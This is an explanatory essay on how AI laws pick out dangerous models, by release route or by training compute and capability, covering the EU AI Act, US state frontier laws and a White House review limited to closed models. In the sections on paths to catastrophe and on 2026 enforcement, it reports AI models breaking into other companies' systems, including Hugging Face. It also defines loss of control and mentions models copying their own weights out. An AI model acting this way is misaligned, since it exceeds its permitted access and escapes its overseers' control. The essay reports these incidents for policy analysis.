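# Regulating AI by how a model is released or by how capable it is

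## Triggers, release routes and paths to catastrophe

Legislators usually want the heavier duties in AI law, such as safety testing and incident reporting, to fall on the few models that could do great damage, so each law needs a criterion for identifying them. Two recent American rules use different criteria. In August 2026 the White House settled a voluntary review of advanced models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing people familiar with the policy, that the review covers only closed models and exempts developers that publish their models for anyone to download. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). California's law on frontier models, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025),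 applies to the developer of any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, whether the developer publishes the model, rents it out or keeps it in-house.

If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and posts it for download, California's law covers it but the federal review does not. The federal review is meant for closed models that are unusually good at breaking into computers, but California's law does not cover such a model if its training took only 5 × 10^25 operations.

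A trigger is the fact that brings a model, service or company under a rule. Often the trigger is a threshold, a fixed value that a regulator compares with some quantity. Whoever exceeds it faces more scrutiny. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor had requested, defines thresholds this way and sorts the candidate quantities into four families: properties of the developer, the cost of making the model, the model's performance, and its impact once people use it. The way a developer releases a model is not one of the four, although the report lists it among the ways in which models differ. But the report also criticizes training compute as a measure because it leaves out how models spread through the economy. Lawmakers therefore have a real choice about whether a law against catastrophe should apply to models based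 on how they are released or how capable they are.

### Five release routes

A model's weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model. The consequences of a release route therefore depend mostly on who has a copy.

| Release route | Who holds the weights | Who can watch use | Can access be withdrawn? |
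|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | The developer | Yes |
| Trusted partners | Usually the developer; sometimes a partner runs its own copy | The developer, unless a partner runs its own copy | Yes, though a partner's own copy has to be recovered |
| API | The provider | The provider sees requests and answers | Yes, for one customer or for all |
| Consumer app | The provider | The provider sees whole conversations | Yes, for one user or for all |
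| Open weights | Everyone who downloads them | Nobody has a general view | No |

A developer's staff, and AI agents acting for them, may use a model for months before anyone outside hears of it. This internal use is easy to forget because the developer has released nothing.

The next wider stage of release is to trusted partners. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 this way on June 26, 2026, to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the US government, and the government approved a broad launch in July. This account comes from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a think tank that objects to the arrangement.

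The API and the consumer app are both forms of hosted access, because the model stays on its provider's servers. An API lets other software send requests to the model, while an app lets people type to it directly. Businesses with enterprise contracts mostly get one or the other on special terms. The difference affects monitoring, because through an API the provider often sees another firm's program and not the person behind it. Identity checks suit a few large customers who rent machines for long training jobs. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that they fit poorly with the many small requests that programs generate. Monitoring each query also directly affects users' privacy. "Can watch" in the table therefore refers to a provider's ability to monitor use, not to how much it actually does.

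Access to a hosted model can end quickly. According to the Center for American Progress, the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on June 12, 2026, and the public lost access to both. If Anthropic had published the weights, the same order would not have stopped the copies people had already downloaded.

Open weights means that the developer publishes the finished parameters and lets anyone download, run and modify them. The developer need not publish the training data, the complete code or the training process, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on the federal review. Modifying usually means fine-tuning. Its legal definition, given in a California Assembly analysis of an earlier bill, SB 1047, is adjusting a trained model's weights by exposing it to additional data. A few people with a modest budget can fine-tune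 a model so that it stops refusing requests. Ansari finds that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, though controls outside it can survive. For example, a cloud company that hosts someone's copy of an open model can still monitor that copy.

A developer can move a model down the table over time, from internal use to an app and then to open weights, but cannot reverse the release of open weights.

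### Training compute and tested capability

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number computers use for fractions. For a language model a rough estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen while the model makes its prediction, and about four happen while the training program works backwards through the model to find out how to adjust it.

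Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well over the 10^25 at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a "systemic risk", and a little over a third of California's 10^26. The same model would reach California's threshold if it were trained on about 42 trillion tokens. In a sparse model, only a small part of the parameters is active for any one token, and the formula counts only the active ones. If 40 billion of the 400 billion parameters are active, the estimate for 15 trillion tokens drops to 3.6 × 10^24, which is below both thresholds.

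The formula covers the main training run, and lawmakers choose what else to count. California's law adds the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities, is harder to count because it is unclear whether the copy's total should include the compute used for the original. Bommasani and colleagues say that distillation and large-scale synthetic data complicate the accounting.

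Compute spent when people use a model can substitute for training compute, because the model can try a problem many times or reason at length before it answers. In Ansari's illustration, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in one that uses these methods. These figures show how large the gap could be and are not measurements.

A capability threshold is based on what the finished model can do rather than on the inputs used to build it. The executive order behind the federal review, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as covered. The federal review therefore has two triggers, a capability threshold and a release route, and a model has to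 meet both. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written capability thresholds into their own safety policies, with stronger security and deployment controls above each threshold. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) makes the fair criticism that both compute and capability thresholds settle what developers must do as models improve but leave mostly open who else may get access to the capabilities.

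The threshold can also be relative. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes to treat a general-purpose system as "frontier" if it is at most a year behind the best on a broad set of standard benchmarks. This threshold moves automatically as models improve. For catastrophic risks, a fixed threshold for dangerous capabilities seems more natural, because a model that can help build a weapon is still dangerous after a better one appears.

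The triggers can also be measured at different times. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model only once it exists and count users only after release. A capability trigger can therefore hold up a release but comes late for rules on how to train. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* also notes this limit, but it describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, so a capability trigger is more closely tied to risk than compute is. The developer chooses the release route, and outsiders can usually check it because download pages and apps are public, except when a model is used only internally.

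Many laws also use company size or type of use as a trigger. American employers with less than $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from some federal record-keeping duties, and banks with $250 billion in assets get extra supervision. Size is an awkward measure for AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a hugely influential model. Laws based on type of use single out, for example, AI that helps decide who gets a job or a place to live. This approach suits harms specific to a particular setting, but it fits poorly with a general model that has many uses, one of which might be helping with a pathogen.

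### Four paths to catastrophic harm

California's law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. According to the Center for American Progress's summary, the 2026 International AI Safety Report sorts frontier AI risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as mass job losses. Job losses build up through wide adoption and call for different rules from sudden disasters, which can happen through four paths.

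One path to catastrophe is misuse by outsiders, in which someone uses a model to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. This takes a capable model and access to it. A provider of hosted access can refuse requests, spot suspicious patterns and close accounts, but no provider has these controls over someone who runs the model from downloaded weights.

An intruder or a disloyal employee can steal a model's weights by copying them from the developer's machines. The thief then has the same access as someone who downloads open weights, even though the developer kept the weights closed and may never have released the model.

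A rival can copy a hosted model by distillation, which means collecting many of its answers and training another model on them. This takes only an account, or many accounts, rather than a break-in. Outsiders can't distill a model that is used only internally, because they never see its answers. The copy is usually less capable than the original, but the rival decides which safeguards it has and where it runs.

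Theft and distillation put a model's capabilities beyond the oversight of the company that was monitoring their use. Any physical harm comes later, when someone misuses those capabilities, perhaps in another country.

*Loss of control* occurs when a model pursues a course that its developer or user did not intend and escapes their efforts to stop it. This can begin during internal use or even earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that some of their models broke into other companies' systems during training, as Xinhua reported in August 2026. A rule triggered by release would have come too late for those incidents.

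### Tracking and evasion

LawAI, a legal research institute, asked in its comments on the draft California report how far a definition is "risk-tracking" and "resilient to circumvention". Both are good tests of a trigger, provided each is defined precisely.

A trigger can fail to track danger by leaving out a dangerous model (a miss) or by catching a harmless one (a false alarm). Moving a threshold trades one error for the other. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP produces fewer misses than one of 10^26, but more false alarms. Some misses occur because the trigger measures the wrong quantity, and moving the threshold hardly helps with those. A specialised biology model, for example, may need very little compute, so President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, set a separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of the general figure.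 Triggers based on release route also produce both errors. A rule that covers only open-weight models catches every harmless small model that a student uploads and misses a dangerous model used internally. A rule that covers only closed models misses an open model that is just as capable of attacking computers.

The errors of a fixed compute threshold also change over time. Training compute for the largest systems has doubled about every six months, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), so the threshold covers more models each year, including many that are no longer remarkable. Meanwhile, better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute, so dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

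How easily a developer can evade a trigger depends on how much expense, delay or lost performance it must accept to escape the trigger while leaving the danger unchanged. A company that avoids a rule on open weights by offering its model through an API instead has escaped the trigger, but it can still monitor users and cut off their access, so the rule has worked as intended. If a company publishes its weights to avoid a review of closed models, the danger remains and has probably grown. The company gives up the income from renting out the model, which is a large loss for a firm that relies on subscriptions and a very small one for a firm that never planned to charge.

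Developers can evade compute thresholds by technical means, such as distilling a stronger model or shifting computation from training to use, or they can simply underreport the compute they used. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Where this is true, the expected penalty for underreporting is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught.

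## European law: market placement, training compute and the open-source exemption

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, uses both kinds of trigger in sequence. A company takes on duties for a general-purpose AI model when it places the model on the Union market, which includes almost any way of supplying it to others. The duties become much heavier if the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the lighter duties. The table draws on the text of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 53* and on its *General FAQ*.

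| The model | What its provider owes |
|---|---|
| General-purpose, placed on the Union market | Technical documentation for the authorities, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data, and an EU representative if the provider is based elsewhere |
| The same, under a free and open-source licence | The copyright policy and the summary |
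| Systemic risk, under any licence | Everything in the top row, plus notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity |

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Only the bottom row deals with catastrophic harm, so for that purpose it matters which models fall into that row.

### General-purpose models and the Union market

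Under the Act, a general-purpose model is one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Because nobody can measure this directly, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative criterion, which a model meets if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (text or speech) or turn text into images or video. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. European law uses this threshold as a rough test of generality and a higher one, 10^25 FLOP, as a rough test of danger.

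The Commission allows for exceptions to the criterion in both directions. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP generates text, but it isn't general-purpose because it can only perform a narrow task. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

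Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The European Commission lists as examples an API, a download from a public repository, a cloud service, a copy installed on a customer's own machines, a chatbot on a website and a mobile app. A company that sells a product built on its own model has also placed the model on the market. A startup that sells a tax-advice app running on its own general-purpose model therefore has the same duties for the model as one that sells API access. Release to a few trusted partners should also count if one of them is in the Union, because the first supply to a downstream company there is enough.

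The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping until their developers place them on the market. It also excludes some purely internal use, but according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), this exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

Market placement is thus a trigger based on release, but it hardly distinguishes between external release routes. A company can't escape it by switching between an API and open weights, but it can try to by excluding the Union from its distribution terms. If it does so clearly, and another company nevertheless builds the model into a system and sells that system in the Union, the European Commission treats the second company as the model's provider. This formally closes the gap, but the second company would have to document a training process it never saw. If a private person in the Union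 downloads the excluded weights for personal use, nobody seems to have any obligations, because nobody has supplied the model commercially there.

### The presumption at 10^25 FLOP

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities, but the provider can try to rebut this. In effect, the legal threshold is based on capability, and compute is a proxy for it until someone produces better evidence.

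Before the main training run starts, a provider should estimate the total compute the model will need. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the provider must keep tracking the total, because later training can push the model over the threshold. Under the Act, only a company that places a model on the market is a provider, but a company that plans to sell in Europe may have to notify the Commission months before it has anything to release.

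With its notification, the provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't have high-impact capabilities. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training isn't finished. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties, not as grounds for exemption. This makes sense because fine-tuning can easily remove some safeguards. The duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

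The European Commission expects the level of capability meant by "the most advanced models" to rise as models improve. This helps with false alarms, because a company that trained a mediocre model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case for rebuttal each year. But it could also free the provider of a dangerous model from the safety duties once better models exist. The Commission could then designate that model individually, but designation also requires capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

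When calculating training compute, providers must generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates private synthetic data for training, the compute used to generate it counts, even for samples the developer discards. If the developer starts from existing weights, the compute that produced them counts too. Safety testing, failed experiments, the training of reward models (auxiliary models that score answers during training) and the training of the parent model in distillation don't count.

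This last exclusion makes a large difference. Suppose a company trains a 70-billion-parameter model partly on text generated by a 400-billion-parameter model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The larger model generates a trillion tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the smaller model on 10 trillion tokens in all takes another 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^13, or 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold. If the larger model's training counted, the total would be 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the threshold.

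Estimates may also be off by up to 30 percent, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25.

Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four techniques for building a model with frontier capabilities below the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller pre-trained model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and spending unusually large amounts of compute on each answer. The Commission's rule on existing weights makes the techniques that build on earlier models less effective, but it does not address compute spent on answers.

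Others think the threshold is too low. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary, but contains no formula or timetable.

The European Commission concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It defends its lower criterion of 10^23 by arguing that compute combines model size and data size in a single number that companies can estimate fairly easily, and that this ease matters most for smaller companies. It is also looking for other criteria that are as easy to apply.

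Compute is a good first filter because it is easy to use, but a first filter should have a low threshold. If a threshold set too low catches a harmless model, the company that trained it knows the facts and has a strong incentive to show that the model is harmless. The Commission, however, has to find any dangerous models that fall below a threshold set too high by itself.

### Designation below the threshold

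The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk regardless of its training compute, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports the Act's enforcement. The provider's extra duties start when the Commission informs it of the decision. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment, but it must give new reasons.

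Annex XIII of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, lists the criteria the Commission must take into account when designating these models. Several describe how the developer built the model: its number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and its training compute, which cost, time or energy use can indicate. Others concern the model's inputs and outputs, such as biological sequences, and its performance on benchmarks, including its autonomy and the tools it can use. The European Commission notes in its guidance on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

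The remaining criteria measure a model's reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users established in the Union have access to it. The Commission also considers the number of registered end users, but the Annex sets no threshold for it.

The release route affects the capability side of the Act through reach, and it does so unevenly. An API provider has a list of customers, while a developer that posts weights for download usually has no registered users, however many people run the model. Counting users suits harms that grow with adoption, such as a fault that spreads through thousands of businesses at once, but not harms such as a biological weapon, for which a single user is enough.

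The criteria on inputs and outputs fit biological risk better. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. The argument works only if ESM3 is general-purpose. That looks doubtful under the indicative criterion, because proteins are neither language nor images, although the Commission leaves room for exceptions. A specialized model could be dangerous and still be too narrow for this part of the Act, and designating it wouldn't bring it within scope.

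### What the open-source exemption waives

A developer that qualifies for the exemption need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the Union, it need not appoint a representative there. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, because publishing the model reveals little about that data.

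To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the model's weights and information on its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. According to the European Commission, a licence fails if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, or requires an extra licence for products with more than a certain number of users. A licence can require credit to the author and distribution on the same terms. It can also restrict dangerous uses, provided the restrictions are proportionate and don't discriminate. Many models that people call open would fail one of these conditions.

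The developer also mustn't make money from access to the model. Charging businesses while letting academics use it free is monetization, and so is offering the model only on the developer's own website with paid access or advertisements. Collecting users' personal data generally counts too, unless it is strictly for security. Optional paid support is allowed if the model works without it.

The Commission gives two reasons for the exemption, both from the Act's recitals. Open models contribute to research and economic growth, and they are already transparent if their weights, architecture and instructions are public. The second reason also explains why the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. Publishing a model can partly replace a documentation file, but it can't replace testing whether the model helps people build weapons. In the Commission's view, an open licence doesn't exempt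 the provider of a systemic-risk model from any of its duties, whereas the American federal review takes the opposite approach.

The exemption favors the release route over which developers have least control, but the duties it waives are documentation duties, and documentation would seldom stop someone from misusing downloaded weights. The threshold leaves a larger gap. If the company in the distillation example posts its 5 × 10^24 FLOP model online, it must provide a copyright policy and a data summary. If it sells the model through an API, it must provide more documentation but still no safety evaluation, unless the Commission designates the model. Lowering the threshold or using designation more actively could therefore affect catastrophic risk a good deal more than ending the exemption, which would change little.

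### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many European companies adapt existing general-purpose models rather than train their own. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* said that companies making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened". The guidelines therefore treat a modifier as the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the modifier doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold.

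| Original model | Its training compute | The modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic risk, compute known | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Systemic risk, compute unknown | Not available | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| No systemic risk, compute known | 6 × 10^23 FLOP | 2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| No systemic risk, compute unknown | Not available | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

A modifier that exceeds the limit has to provide documentation only for its own changes. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the Act's presumption applies to the modified model too, and the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on the full safety duties. The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same data takes more compute for a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications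 currently exceed the limit.

The one-third threshold is far above the compute needed to make a model more dangerous. Fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model in the table's top row on 10 million tokens, so that it stops refusing requests, would take 6 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^7, or 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP. That is one five-hundred-thousandth of the compute that would make the person doing it a provider. Someone planning an attack would be unlikely to file a notification anyway. It matters more whether the original developer has to anticipate such changes. The Commission justifies the one-third rule partly on the ground that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including fine-tuning that removes safeguards.

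The rule also leaves a gap just below the threshold. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues the training with 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.1 × 10^25. The first company stayed below 10^25, and the second used only 22 percent of the original compute, so on the indicative criteria neither is the provider of a model with systemic risk. The Commission could still argue that the second company changed the model's capabilities significantly, but it would first have to find out about the model.

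### The Code of Practice

The Act states the safety duties in general terms, and providers can show they meet them by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk, though others may follow it voluntarily. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), it requires each provider to write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers and thresholds for unacceptable risk. A provider that comes under the safety duties because of its model's training compute therefore has to set its own finer thresholds. The same paper criticizes the Code for giving too little guidance on how to put these requirements into practice.

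Signing the Code is voluntary, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties but must show by other means how it meets them, and it can expect more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code and may take their commitments into account when setting fines. Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act.

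### Changes and enforcement in 2026

In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its best-known change delays the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate part of the Act based mainly on what a system is for, until December 2027 or August 2028. The compute threshold is still 10^25 in the European Commission's *Article 51*, which shows the law as of July 27, 2026. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity by a formal act. It widened the exclusive authority of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose models, to cover most systems that a company builds on a model from another company in its corporate group.

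A new provision in the omnibus bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, if their providers lack reasonable safeguards. The ban applies however a system is released, and the release route affects only what the provider must do when users get around the safeguards. The provider must then take corrective measures that are reasonable for that route, and the recital names open-source release as an example.

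The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (Euronews, 2026) described Brussels that day as the world's top AI regulator. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

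The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties, so the 10^25 compute threshold already affects enforcement. In September, a Commission spokesman was asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

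In one of those incidents, which OpenAI confirmed in July, its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Yicai's Chinese business news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The AI Office considers that providers of systemic-risk models must report serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including when a model copies its own weights out.

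By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the Union, and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. They urged the Union to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also asked it to build the capacity to check what providers declare about their compute and test results, since the Act's most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

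## American law: compute, company size and a federal review limited to closed models

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that apply to developers according to training compute and revenue. The White House runs a voluntary review of closed models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress since July 2026, would replace much of the state laws with a similar federal law.

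### State laws with a shared threshold

New York and Illinois use California's threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model, and in all three states any company that trains one is a frontier developer, whatever its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and protect their model weights. The deadlines and penalties below come from the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, and most of the dates from the accounting firm KPMG.

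| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
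| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, for large developers |
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed December 2025, in force January 1, 2027 | Signed July 6, 2026, in force January 1, 2027 |

The Illinois law's duties on safety frameworks and audits start on January 1, 2028, a year after the rest of the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

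California's law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. "Use" covers an app or an API, and "copying" and "modification" cover open weights, so the definition treats every external release route alike. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate the model doesn't count, but letting a group of companies use it early to find bugs in their own software probably does. The other two states follow California's definitions closely. Deployment determines only when the transparency report is due, and the developer comes under the law earlier, when it starts training.

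The revenue threshold is less neutral. A company that gives its weights away can spend heavily on training and earn little from the model. If such a company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and earns $60 million a year, California requires it to provide a transparency report and incident reports, but not a safety framework. A company that rents out an equally capable model is more likely to pass the $500 million threshold. Meta gets no such relief for publishing weights, because the threshold counts all its revenue, including advertising.

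The shared definitions seem deliberate. Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with California supplying the transparency duties, New York an oversight office and Illinois the audit. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but it was removed during months of negotiation under heavy industry influence, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The Illinois bill then passed the state's House unanimously and its Senate almost unanimously. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result a de facto national framework. That description is fair because few developers of such models could realistically avoid all three states. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have proposed similar laws, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

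The figure of 10^26 comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Companies training models above that threshold had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, how they protected the weights and the results of safety tests. The order defined the models of concern by capability, such as being able to help substantially with biological weapons, and used compute as a stand-in until the department wrote better criteria. The reporting rule covered both open and closed models, and the order's only response to the special risks of open weights was to ask for a study. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Center for American Progress now considers its requirements small compared with the program that Trump's administration has built.

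State chatbot laws instead regulate a consumer product, regardless of how capable its underlying model is. California's SB 243 covers companies that run companion chatbots and requires them to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that they are talking to software. The law covers a startup whose companion app runs on a small open model, but not a developer that sells a far more powerful model only to engineering firms. This approach suits harms such as a lonely teenager becoming dependent on a chatbot, which has a lot to do with the app's design and very little to do with whether the model could hack a power company. For the same reason, chatbot laws do almost nothing to prevent such an attack.

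### Executive Order 14409

The federal review began with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order contains no compute threshold. It gave the Treasury, the Department of War and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to create the classified cyber benchmark and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government to determine whether a model is covered while it is still in development. If it is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can use the model to strengthen their defenses before attackers get it.

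An earlier draft, which the White House rejected in May, would have given the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *BGR Analysis Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order 06.02.2026* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from tuning a model to the test, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the National Security Agency set the threshold sensibly. The benchmark covers only cyber ability, so the review misses a model that is mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone grow a pathogen.

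The order expressly bars the use of this part to create mandatory licensing or preclearance, so a developer that declines a review breaks no rule, but it may still be taking a risk. The Center for American Progress calls the program voluntary in name only, because the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic ten days after the order. Critics on the right agree, including Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, who describes a "de facto licensing regime" in Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

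The order's text does not distinguish open models from closed ones. Whether a model is covered depends only on the cyber threshold, and a developer planning to publish weights could ask for a review like any other developer.

### The exemption for open models

The framework that carries out the order introduced the restriction to closed models. White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on August 4. According to people briefed on it who spoke to Axios' *Scoop*, it defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also provides that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

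Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. Xinhua, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that developers and the White House might disagree over what counts as state of the art, although people familiar with the plan expected models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to qualify. A company can therefore apply only the "closed-source" part of the definition to its own model with confidence. Even so, Nolan reports that companies working with open weights are unsure whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

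The administration has not published its reasons for the exemption, but others have offered explanations. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework is a way for companies to cooperate with the government before release, and "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. He considers any restriction on Chinese models a separate fight. Another person familiar with the discussions said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* that American companies want the government's goodwill and China doesn't care about it.

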